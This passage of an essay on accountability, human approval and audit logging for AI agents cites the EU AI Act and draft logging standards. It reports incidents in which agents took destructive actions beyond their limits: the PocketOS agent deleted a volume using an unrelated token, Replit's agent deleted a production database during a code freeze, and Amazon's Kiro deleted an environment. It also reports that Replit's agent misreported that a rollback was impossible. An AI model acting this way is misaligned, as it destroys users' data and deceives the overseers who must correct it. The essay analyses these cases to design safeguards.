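The PocketOS agent broke all four. When it hit a credential error, it chose to delete a volume, using a token from an unrelated file and guessing that only the test system would be affected. Abdelwahab also argues that people who realise they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to keep going. He gives no figures for this, and tired engineers have also made many outages worse by improvising.

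An agent also makes it harder to tell the author of a change from its approver. If the on-call engineer asks an agent for a repair and then approves its edit, the record contains two names, but she has approved her own request. The organization should treat her and the agent as a single author and require another person's approval. A second agent is a poor substitute because one engineer could run both agents, and in the Hugging Face incident other agents approved a malicious code change.

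The shop can still pre-approve some of an agent's actions by approving individual tools instead of the agent itself. Barrett and colleagues recommend small administrative interfaces that each do one thing, rather than a general command line. The shop can't meaningfully pre-approve a command line, because nobody knows in advance what the agent will type. But a tool that restarts one copy of checkout has much the same effect whatever led the agent to call it, so the shop can review it once, like a script. The shop should also cap how often the tool runs, since an agent that keeps retrying could restart checkout forty times.

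### Emergency access and the choice of auditor

Suppose the database engineer doesn't answer her phone at 02:12. The on-call engineer could use break-glass access to let the edit through without a second approval, but the organization would then have to decide who reviews it afterwards.

Barrett and colleagues describe two kinds of audit at Google, with different auditors. The first checks whether staff follow good practice, and Google usually leaves it to the team concerned. For example, a team of reliability engineers might review the last on-call shift's break-glass events at its weekly meeting. Teammates know the work well enough to notice when someone keeps opening an unusual resource they probably don't need. Review by teammates also puts some pressure on everyone to use the normal tools. If the same task repeatedly needs emergency access, the team learns that it lacks a safe tool for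 it.

A central team usually does the second kind, which looks for security breaches. An attacker might take over an account in one team and use it to reach another. Each team would see one or two odd events, and only someone who can see activity across teams could connect them. The central team can also set up extra alarms without telling many people how they work.

In both kinds of audit, the auditor needs the right objective and enough context to know what an action does and, ideally, why the person needed to perform it. The right objective is harder to ensure, because a teammate may be a friend of the person under review and an outside auditor may want the company's business again. According to Google Cloud, security teams at Google that are separate from engineering and operations make the initial investigation when they detect a policy violation.

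When an agent makes a change, no single team has all the context. The checkout team knows that the service runs as three copies, and the team that maintains the agent knows which tools and instructions it had. The agent's team also has an interest in finding that its agent behaved sensibly. The shop could therefore have a checkout engineer lead the review, with someone from the agent's team there to answer questions.

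Google's method for choosing what to investigate would also need some adjustment for agents. Its logs distinguish events caused by people from those caused by services, partly so that investigators can prioritize human access. A company that copied this method and ran its agents under service accounts might investigate the agents' actions last.

Barrett and colleagues warn that without a culture that values careful auditing, "audits can become rubber stamps" and break-glass use can become an everyday occurrence. This is a judgment from experience, not a measurement, but it fits the Norwegian hospital where emergency access became routine. They also point out that a log entry showing that someone opened an interactive session doesn't show what the person did in it. If an emergency calls for more access, the shop should unlock one extra tool for one session rather than give the agent a command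 line.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a platform on which an agent builds and runs software from plain-language instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent any change to production. The freeze evidently didn't remove the agent's ability to delete data.

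The public record consists mainly of Lemkin's posts, which include the agent's answers to his questions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but in a later post reproduced by LatestLY he wrote that "the rollback did work". If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

Masad accepted responsibility on Replit's behalf. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never be possible. NDTV reported that he also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production databases, worked on its rollback system, and started building a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The separation is probably the most useful change, because it still works when an agent ignores its instructions.

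### Amazon's Kiro and the disputed outage

Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was involved in a 13-hour interruption at AWS in mid-December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026). Employees said the company treated its AI tools as extensions of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which is normally required.

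In a public reply, Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and denied that AI was the cause. It said the event was extremely limited and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. The engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. Amazon didn't address in the reply whether Kiro chose to delete the environment.

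These accounts conflict less than the dispute between Amazon and the newspaper suggests. A narrower role would presumably have blocked the deletion, and a more cautious choice by the agent would have avoided the harm even with the broad role. Amazon is right that an engineer with that role could have deleted the environment by hand, but the public evidence doesn't show whether one would have. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no comparison.

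The newspaper and Amazon also disagreed about a second incident. The newspaper reported that Amazon had acknowledged one and said it didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service". Amazon publicly called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire, a technology news site, that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The dispute therefore seems to be about which part of the company it happened in.

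Amazon accepted that its access controls were at fault and introduced mandatory peer review for production access. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* argues that adding such safeguards only afterwards "sits uneasily" with the claim of user error. That inference is weak, because a company that blamed its access controls would naturally tighten them. The Stack makes a better criticism, that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule concerns access for an agent. It also matters whether the peer approves each change or only the access, because one approval of access could cover dozens of changes that nobody has looked at.

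In March 2026 a similar argument broke out over Amazon's shopping site. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout. According to the Financial Times, an internal document prepared for a meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon replied that AI-written code had caused none of the incidents. In one, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

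According to an internal Amazon note reported by CNBC, changes to the most critical parts of the store would face "controlled friction", but Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Both could be true if the friction applies to every change, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it.

### PocketOS, Cursor and Railway

The PocketOS deletion is better documented because the customer and the cloud provider both published first-hand accounts containing the same deletion command. The customer and the provider disagree about who was at fault.

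Jer Crane, the founder, had created the token to manage his services' web addresses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane blames Cursor, whose safety rules the agent broke, and above all Railway. He complains that Railway deleted a production volume on a single request without confirmation, that it kept backups in the volume they were meant to protect, and that every token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything.

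Abdelwahab disputes the last point. Railway offers tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and a project token can be restricted to one environment, such as staging. The token the agent found had access to the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token "didn't make it obvious" which kind to choose. But except for outside apps that a user signs in to, none of the limits he lists restricts which operations a token can perform. So a project token that could manage web addresses in production might also have been able to delete the production volume. Crane seems to have been wrong that tokens had no limits at all, but right that he couldn't easily get one that did only what he needed.

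The two accounts also differ on the damage, mainly because the men wrote at different times. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane had restored a three-month-old backup and was rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab later reported that Railway had recovered the full database. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the interface, but Railway also keeps copies offsite. The data loss was temporary, but car rental firms spent a Saturday serving customers whose bookings they couldn't find.

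No one accepted responsibility for the whole incident. Crane doesn't discuss what PocketOS might have done differently, except to write that he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. He leaves Anthropic's responsibility, as the maker of the model, for another article. Railway accepted part of the fault. In *Undoable volume deletes* (1 May 2026), it announced that volumes deleted through its API would now remain recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through its website already did.

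This protects other customers too, including those who have never heard of PocketOS, but only if somebody notices the deletion within two days. An agent using Railway's newer MCP server can still pick the wrong predefined tool, so Abdelwahab goes too far when he claims that it can't "go rogue" because the tools are predefined.

### Five people or teams who might answer

Masad could settle the question of responsibility in one post because Replit supplied the agent, the platform and the database. PocketOS had bought these from different companies, so each could point to another. The checkout repair is closer to the second case, even though most of the people involved work for the same shop:

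| Who | What they could have done differently | Why they shouldn't answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| The person who asked (the on-call engineer) | Asked for a diagnosis first, then a repair | She may not have seen the figure of 50 before the edit |
| The approver (the database engineer) | Multiplied the limit by three | She may have seen only what the approval screen showed |
| The team that owns the agent | Told the agent to check how many copies a service runs | It didn't know about this repair |
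| The owner of the target system (the checkout team) | Made the service reject any limit above 30 | It may not have expected an agent to edit the file |
| The supplier of the agent or model | Trained or configured it to check such sums | It knows nothing about the shop's database |

The usual argument for holding the person who requested a change responsible is that she is easy to identify. Doing so also stops her from blaming the agent. But when a monitoring alert starts the agent, there is no requester. Holding the requester responsible can also be unfair, because she may have had no way to change the agent's permissions or the approval screen.

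Holding the approver responsible gives her approval some meaning. But if she expects to take all the blame, she has good reason to refuse every request at night, including those that would end an outage. If everyone assumes responsibility is shared, the engineer and the approver may each rely on the other to check the sum.

The owner of the target system is often in the best position to prevent a repeat. A cap of 30 in checkout's configuration would stop an agent, a script or an engineer. Crane makes this argument about Railway. He calls an agent's written safety rules "advisory, not enforcing" and wants the limits built into tokens and interfaces. A supplier can prevent the same mistake for many customers at once. But being able to prevent the mistake doesn't make the owner or the supplier responsible for the decision to raise the limit on a particular night.

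The shop can avoid much of this argument by naming one owner for each change before it happens and separate owners for the fixes afterwards. The on-call engineer owns the 02:13 edit, since she asked for it and can watch the result. If an alert starts the agent, the agent's team owns the change until someone on call takes over. The owner explains what happened and makes sure that somebody reverses or repairs the change. The checkout team then adds the cap, and the agent's team makes the agent check the number of copies. These assignments do not determine who is legally liable.

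### How a blameless review can have a named owner

Many engineering teams hold blameless reviews after an incident. Participants assume that people acted reasonably on what they knew at the time, and look for the conditions that made the mistake easy. These teams can still name an owner, because the owner's duty is to explain what happened and see the fixes through, and she can do that without being punished.

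In the checkout case, reviewers would ask the database engineer why 50 looked right to her. Perhaps the approval screen showed the agent's sum, 110 + 50 = 160, but didn't mention the three copies. The shop can then add the number of copies to the screen. If she expected a reprimand, she might claim to have checked the total herself, and the screen would stay as it was.

For more than twenty years, Amazon staff have reviewed incidents together, whether or not customers noticed them, in a process called Correction of Error. "User error" is a poor conclusion for such a review because it doesn't explain why the user was able to make that error. Amazon gave a better explanation in its March statement, which said that its systems had allowed a team's error "to have broader impact than it should have". That covers both the mistake and something the company can fix.

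Blameless review isn't suited to deliberate misuse, so a company needs a separate process for it. According to Google Cloud, Google's security teams first establish whether a violation was intentional, accidental or the result of a fault or poor controls. They remedy accidents directly and escalate suspected malice. A reprimand can't deter an agent, and the PocketOS agent's long confession didn't repair anything, so any consequence has to be a change to the agent's permissions, tools, instructions or model.

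### Whether people can keep approving carefully

Nobody asked a second person to approve the damaging action in any of these incidents. They show what can happen when nobody checks, but they are poor evidence on how well frequent approval works, such as requiring a human to approve everything an agent does. Approval fatigue is a different problem, in which people receive so many requests that they stop reading them.

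Doctors in Riyadh overrode drug alerts so often that they stopped giving useful reasons, although most of the overrides that pharmacists checked were appropriate. Overriding alerts probably became a habit because it was usually the right decision. People who review an AI agent's requests could form a similar habit of approving them if the requests are nearly always sensible.

Approvals without comment rose at the software company that He and colleagues studied, but this is weaker evidence because a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to add. Neither study measured engineers approving an agent's actions during an outage, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

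Kiro's default setting seems particularly prone to this problem. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation before any action unless the user configures it otherwise. In the longer version of the checkout repair, that would mean 43 requests, 40 of them only to read something. At 30 seconds each, the engineer would spend more than 21 minutes approving them while customers couldn't pay. She would also be approving her own agent's work, so the shop would still need a second person to approve it.

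An approver who reviews fewer requests can catch more of the harmful ones. Suppose agents make 1,000 requests a month, five of which are harmful, and an approver tired from reviewing them all catches 20% of the harmful ones. She stops one. Now suppose the company sends her only the 100 riskiest requests, which include four of the harmful ones, and she catches 80% of those. She stops about three. To do better with the full list, she would have to catch more than 64% of the harmful requests. The result depends on whether her attention recovers with fewer requests and on how well the company ranks them by risk.

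The shop can also make each approval harder to give without thinking. Crane suggests requiring a person to type a volume's name, or confirm by text message or email, before the volume can be deleted, so that an agent can't complete the step itself. Railway's website already lets users review a set of proposed changes together before any of them takes effect. The database engineer could likewise review the edit and the restart as one plan, and consider whether the restart is worth the interrupted payments.

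Replit and Railway mostly chose remedies, such as separate databases and a 48-hour delay on deletions, that work even if the person on call has stopped reading the requests. These remedies can't prevent every kind of harm. An agent can leak a customer's address in a second, and delaying deletions won't undo the leak. Human approval makes the most sense for actions like that, which are rare, serious and hard to undo.

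The shop can test whether its approvers read requests by occasionally sending them one with a planted error, such as a limit of 5,000, and having the gateway block it even if they approve. A low refusal rate on ordinary requests wouldn't show whether they read them, because the requests may have been good. If approvers let most of the planted errors through, the shop should send them fewer requests and put the cap of 30 into the configuration.

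## What laws and standards require

The shop has so far chosen its own fields, reviewers and retention period. The EU AI Act is the law that deals most directly with AI logs. Its logging duties cover only systems that it classes as high-risk, either because they serve certain sensitive purposes or because they are part of a regulated product.

### What a high-risk system must log

As the European Commission's *Article 12* sets out, a high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to three purposes:

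- identifying situations that may make the system a risk or lead to a substantial modification of it
- helping the provider (the company that supplies the system) monitor it after it goes on the market
- helping the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) monitor its operation

The appliedAI Institute, which publishes engineering guidance on the Act, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record for these purposes.

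If a high-risk agent had made the checkout repair, the company would have to decide for itself which fields to log. The first purpose is a good reason to record the model version and configuration, since without them nobody can tell when the system changed. It is also a reason to record the refused request for a limit of 500. But a company that left out both could reply that the Act requires only a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and Article 12 wouldn't settle the dispute.

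Article 12 lists what the log must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people from a distance, for example by their faces. That log must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list doesn't include the person who ordered the search.

Article 12 also sets no retention period and doesn't require logs to be protected against alteration. It doesn't rule out keeping them in a plain text file that any employee could edit, although the Act's separate cybersecurity requirements might.

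### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control. Article 26 requires the same of deployers, who must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law requires.

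The words "under their control" matter for agents because several companies may hold parts of the record. If the shop rented its agent, the vendor might hold the records of model calls while the shop held the gateway's log. Each would have to keep only its own part. A shop that built its own agent would probably be both provider and deployer.

The duty covers logs that the AI system itself generates. This arguably excludes the production server's log, which showed the restart that never reached the logger. A company could therefore keep every log the Act requires and still delete the server's log, removing the evidence that the others are incomplete.

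Some faults also take more than six months to appear. If the limit of 50 first failed the following summer, the company could lawfully have deleted the records of the edit by then.

Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system. They must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using it. The article doesn't specify how often anyone should read the logs, or require anyone to compare them with what actually changed.

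### Whether the Act requires a reason

Neither Article 12 nor Article 26 requires a record of the reason for each action. The closest requirement applies to police who use biometric identification on recorded material to search for a suspect or a convicted person. They must request authorisation from a court or an administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours. They must also document each use in the case file and limit it to what is strictly necessary to investigate a specific offence. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use. The rule exempts the first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts.

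This closely resembles break-glass access with a case number. The police can act first, but they must ask someone outside the investigation for approval within two days, and the offence gives that person something to check.

No such rule applies to most other high-risk systems. The Act gives some people affected by an AI-assisted decision a right to an explanation, but a company can write that explanation long after the decision, which raises the same problems as asking an agent the next morning to explain its actions.

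### Whether the checkout agent is high-risk

The checkout agent is probably not high-risk. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples from Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, and repairing an online shop isn't among them. Critical infrastructure is the closest, but that entry covers AI used as a safety component in running things such as road traffic, electricity supply or critical digital infrastructure.

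Whether the system is high-risk depends on what it is for, so the same software could be high-risk elsewhere. For example, the agent would be much harder to classify if an electricity company used it to restart the software that keeps its network within safe limits.

The shop could also end up with a listed use if it gave the audit trail to a second AI system that scored engineers on how carefully they approve requests. That system could be high-risk because it evaluates employees, even though the agent that made the repair is not.

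### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU published an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in its Official Journal on 24 July, and the law took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates in Article 113:

| High-risk system | Duties now start on | Delay |
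|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for the sensitive uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Systems embedded in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 | 24 months |

An unofficial copy of the Act, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, shows the same two dates beside the record-keeping rule. So no company has to follow Article 12 yet, and anyone using a compliance guide should check whether it reflects the amendment.

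### Existing rules that cover agents without naming them

The first logging rules the shop has to follow probably won't mention agents. They apply to a type of system or a type of change, so they cover the work whether a person, a script or an agent does it.

Checkout takes card payments, so the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies. Card companies impose this standard on businesses through contracts. It specifies which events to log, what each entry must contain and how to protect the entries. Businesses must keep the entries for at least 12 months, twice the AI Act's minimum. Each entry has to identify a user, but if the agent uses the engineer's token, the entry will identify her instead of the agent.

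A SOC 2 report is an outside auditor's assessment of a company's controls, often produced because business customers want one. One of its criteria, change management, covers how the company authorises, tests, approves and documents changes. An auditor could pick the 02:13 edit from a list of production changes and ask to see the approval. The shop couldn't excuse a missing approval by saying that an agent had made the change.

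Sharif maps the proposed Agent Audit Trail format to both regimes. For change management, the mapping relies on records of the agent's own lifecycle, such as edits to its configuration. It leaves out what the agent changed in checkout, which an auditor will probably care about more.

Financial rules can also apply. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) cites the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the EU's payment services directive as requiring transactions to be attributable, authorised and auditable. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that an ordinary log might contain only "payment executed", with no link to the person who wanted the payment or approved it. The shop would need that link if the checkout agent began refunding customers whose payments the restart had interrupted.

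### Guidance without legal force

An international AI safety meeting held in Singapore in May 2026 produced a report on agents that lists ten principles for managing their risks, including least privilege, traceable identity, auditability and human oversight. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the meeting's findings.

The principles are not binding. Support for them also varies, and the contributors regard multi-agent systems as still being researched. The principles spread responsibility across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, on the grounds that none of them can make an agent trustworthy alone. In the checkout repair, for example, the shop can record the approval, but perhaps only the vendor knows exactly which model version ran.

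NIST's 1997 bulletin is advice too. Its basic event record works for an agent, provided that the agent has an ID of its own.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish voluntary standards, which become binding mainly when a contract or law refers to them. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how organisations manage AI. ISO/IEC 24970 addresses AI system logging, although Sharif describes it as a standard on lifecycle processes. Sharif also maps the format to prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard on transparency. Standards like these could supply the detail that Article 12 lacks, but a developer's claim to meet one is not an independent assessment.

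### What an Internet-Draft is worth

Sharif's Agent Audit Trail and the architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF. A draft is valid for at most six months, and its authors can replace it at any time. Each carries a warning to cite it only as "work in progress". The current version of the Agent Audit Trail, dated 19 August 2026, expires on 19 February 2027, and the architecture on 11 March.

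No IETF group has adopted either draft. Their names begin with "draft-sharif" and "draft-kuehlewind", while the names of adopted drafts normally begin with "draft-ietf". Sharif's draft gives its intended status as "Standards Track", but that is only Sharif's aim.

Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF in May for a session to form a working group. The group would have defined common audit records and a way to pass audit information between services. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and the published history doesn't include a reason. The refusal could reflect doubts about the idea, its timing or its overlap with other groups.

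The shop can still borrow good ideas from a draft, but it shouldn't treat one as legal advice. Sharif's draft gets several points about the AI Act wrong:

- It places the six-month retention rule in Article 12, which has no such rule.
- It claims that Article 12 requires logging to conform to recognised standards. The article does not contain this requirement.
- It treats recording the period of each use as a general duty, although Article 12 requires this only for remote biometric identification.
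- It gives 2 August 2026 as the date of full application, even in the version published three weeks after the amendment took effect.

### The texts compared

| | AI Act, high-risk systems generally | AI Act, remote biometric identification | Sharif | Kühlewind and Birkholz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | No specific field | People who verified the result | Agent and software version; a person if one overrides the agent | The party acting and the party it acts for |
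| Action | Events relevant to risk, modification and monitoring | Time of each use, database searched, input behind each match | Type, details and outcome, with arguments only as a hash | Linked records from the user's side, the agent and the service |
| Reason | None | None in the log; most police searches of recordings need authorisation tied to an offence | Required when the agent hands a decision to someone else; otherwise optional | The user's prompts and approvals, and the agent's decisions |
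| Integrity | None in Article 12 | None in Article 12 | Hash chain, with optional signatures | Optional signed evidence and an optional outside log |
| Retention | At least six months | At least six months | 12 months recommended for high-risk systems, six for others | An audit store, run by an outsider or by the agent's operator |
| Review | Deployer monitors operation | Also, people verify results and police report annually | Software checks the chain, the times and the order of records | An auditor reconstructs events afterwards |

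The largest gap in the table is in the row on reasons. Sharif's format requires a reason, such as low confidence, when the agent stops and hands a decision to a person, but not when the agent itself edits the configuration. A log can include the agent's reasoning, but only as a hash. The European rules for drug manufacturing are stricter on this point than any text in the table, because they expect a documented reason for changing or deleting important data.

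*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, bounded by what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. It finds few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions. The conditions are also a useful test of such rules. Article 12 doesn't ensure that actions can be traced to a person, because it doesn't require logs to name anyone except in biometric identification. It doesn't address delegation either. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when certain high-risk systems help make decisions about them, which is a necessary first step toward challenging those decisions.

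### Whether logging should be mandatory now

The case for common rules is clearest when several companies' agents work on one task. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. All three companies may keep logs, but if the logs share no identifiers and record different things, the user can't show which agent made the mistake or work out whom to ask for a refund.

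Companies may not adopt a shared log format on their own. A company whose agent made a mistake gains little from a log that proves it, and a shared format works only if other companies adopt it too. A study cited by Surapani and colleagues found 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, and investigators can't learn a new log format for each one.

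The case for waiting is that nobody yet knows which format is good, as Sharif's own revisions suggest. The first version, in March 2026, didn't require software to write any entry before an action. Sharif acknowledged this gap and closed it in August. A law adopting the March version would have obliged companies to build logs with the same gap. Laws take much longer to amend, as the effort to move two dates in the AI Act shows.

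People can also agree that a problem exists without agreeing on what to standardise. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* record a non-binding show of hands on a related subject, how agents communicate. Attendees voted 155 to 30 that the need for systems to work together was clear, but 124 to 38 that the proposed initial scope was wrong. People might well divide over logging rules in the same way.

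Mandatory logging can also encourage companies that fear a fine to save everything, because an inspector can see at once that a log is missing but may take days to find that it is useless. The shop could keep the full text of all 40 diagnostic calls and still have no approval field. If the rule also required a written reason for every call, the shop might get the same filler that the Riyadh hospitals got from their doctors.

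A rule could avoid much of this by testing whether a reviewer can answer questions from the records. An inspector would pick a few production changes at random, and the company would have a day to show who asked for each one, which agent made it, what changed and who approved it. Extra records would only slow the company down. Such inspections cost more than checking that a file exists, and two companies could both pass even if nobody could combine their records.

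The strongest candidate for an early common rule is a shared identifier that stays with a request as it passes from one company's agent to another's. No company can create one alone, and it would remain useful even if every other field in the log later changed.
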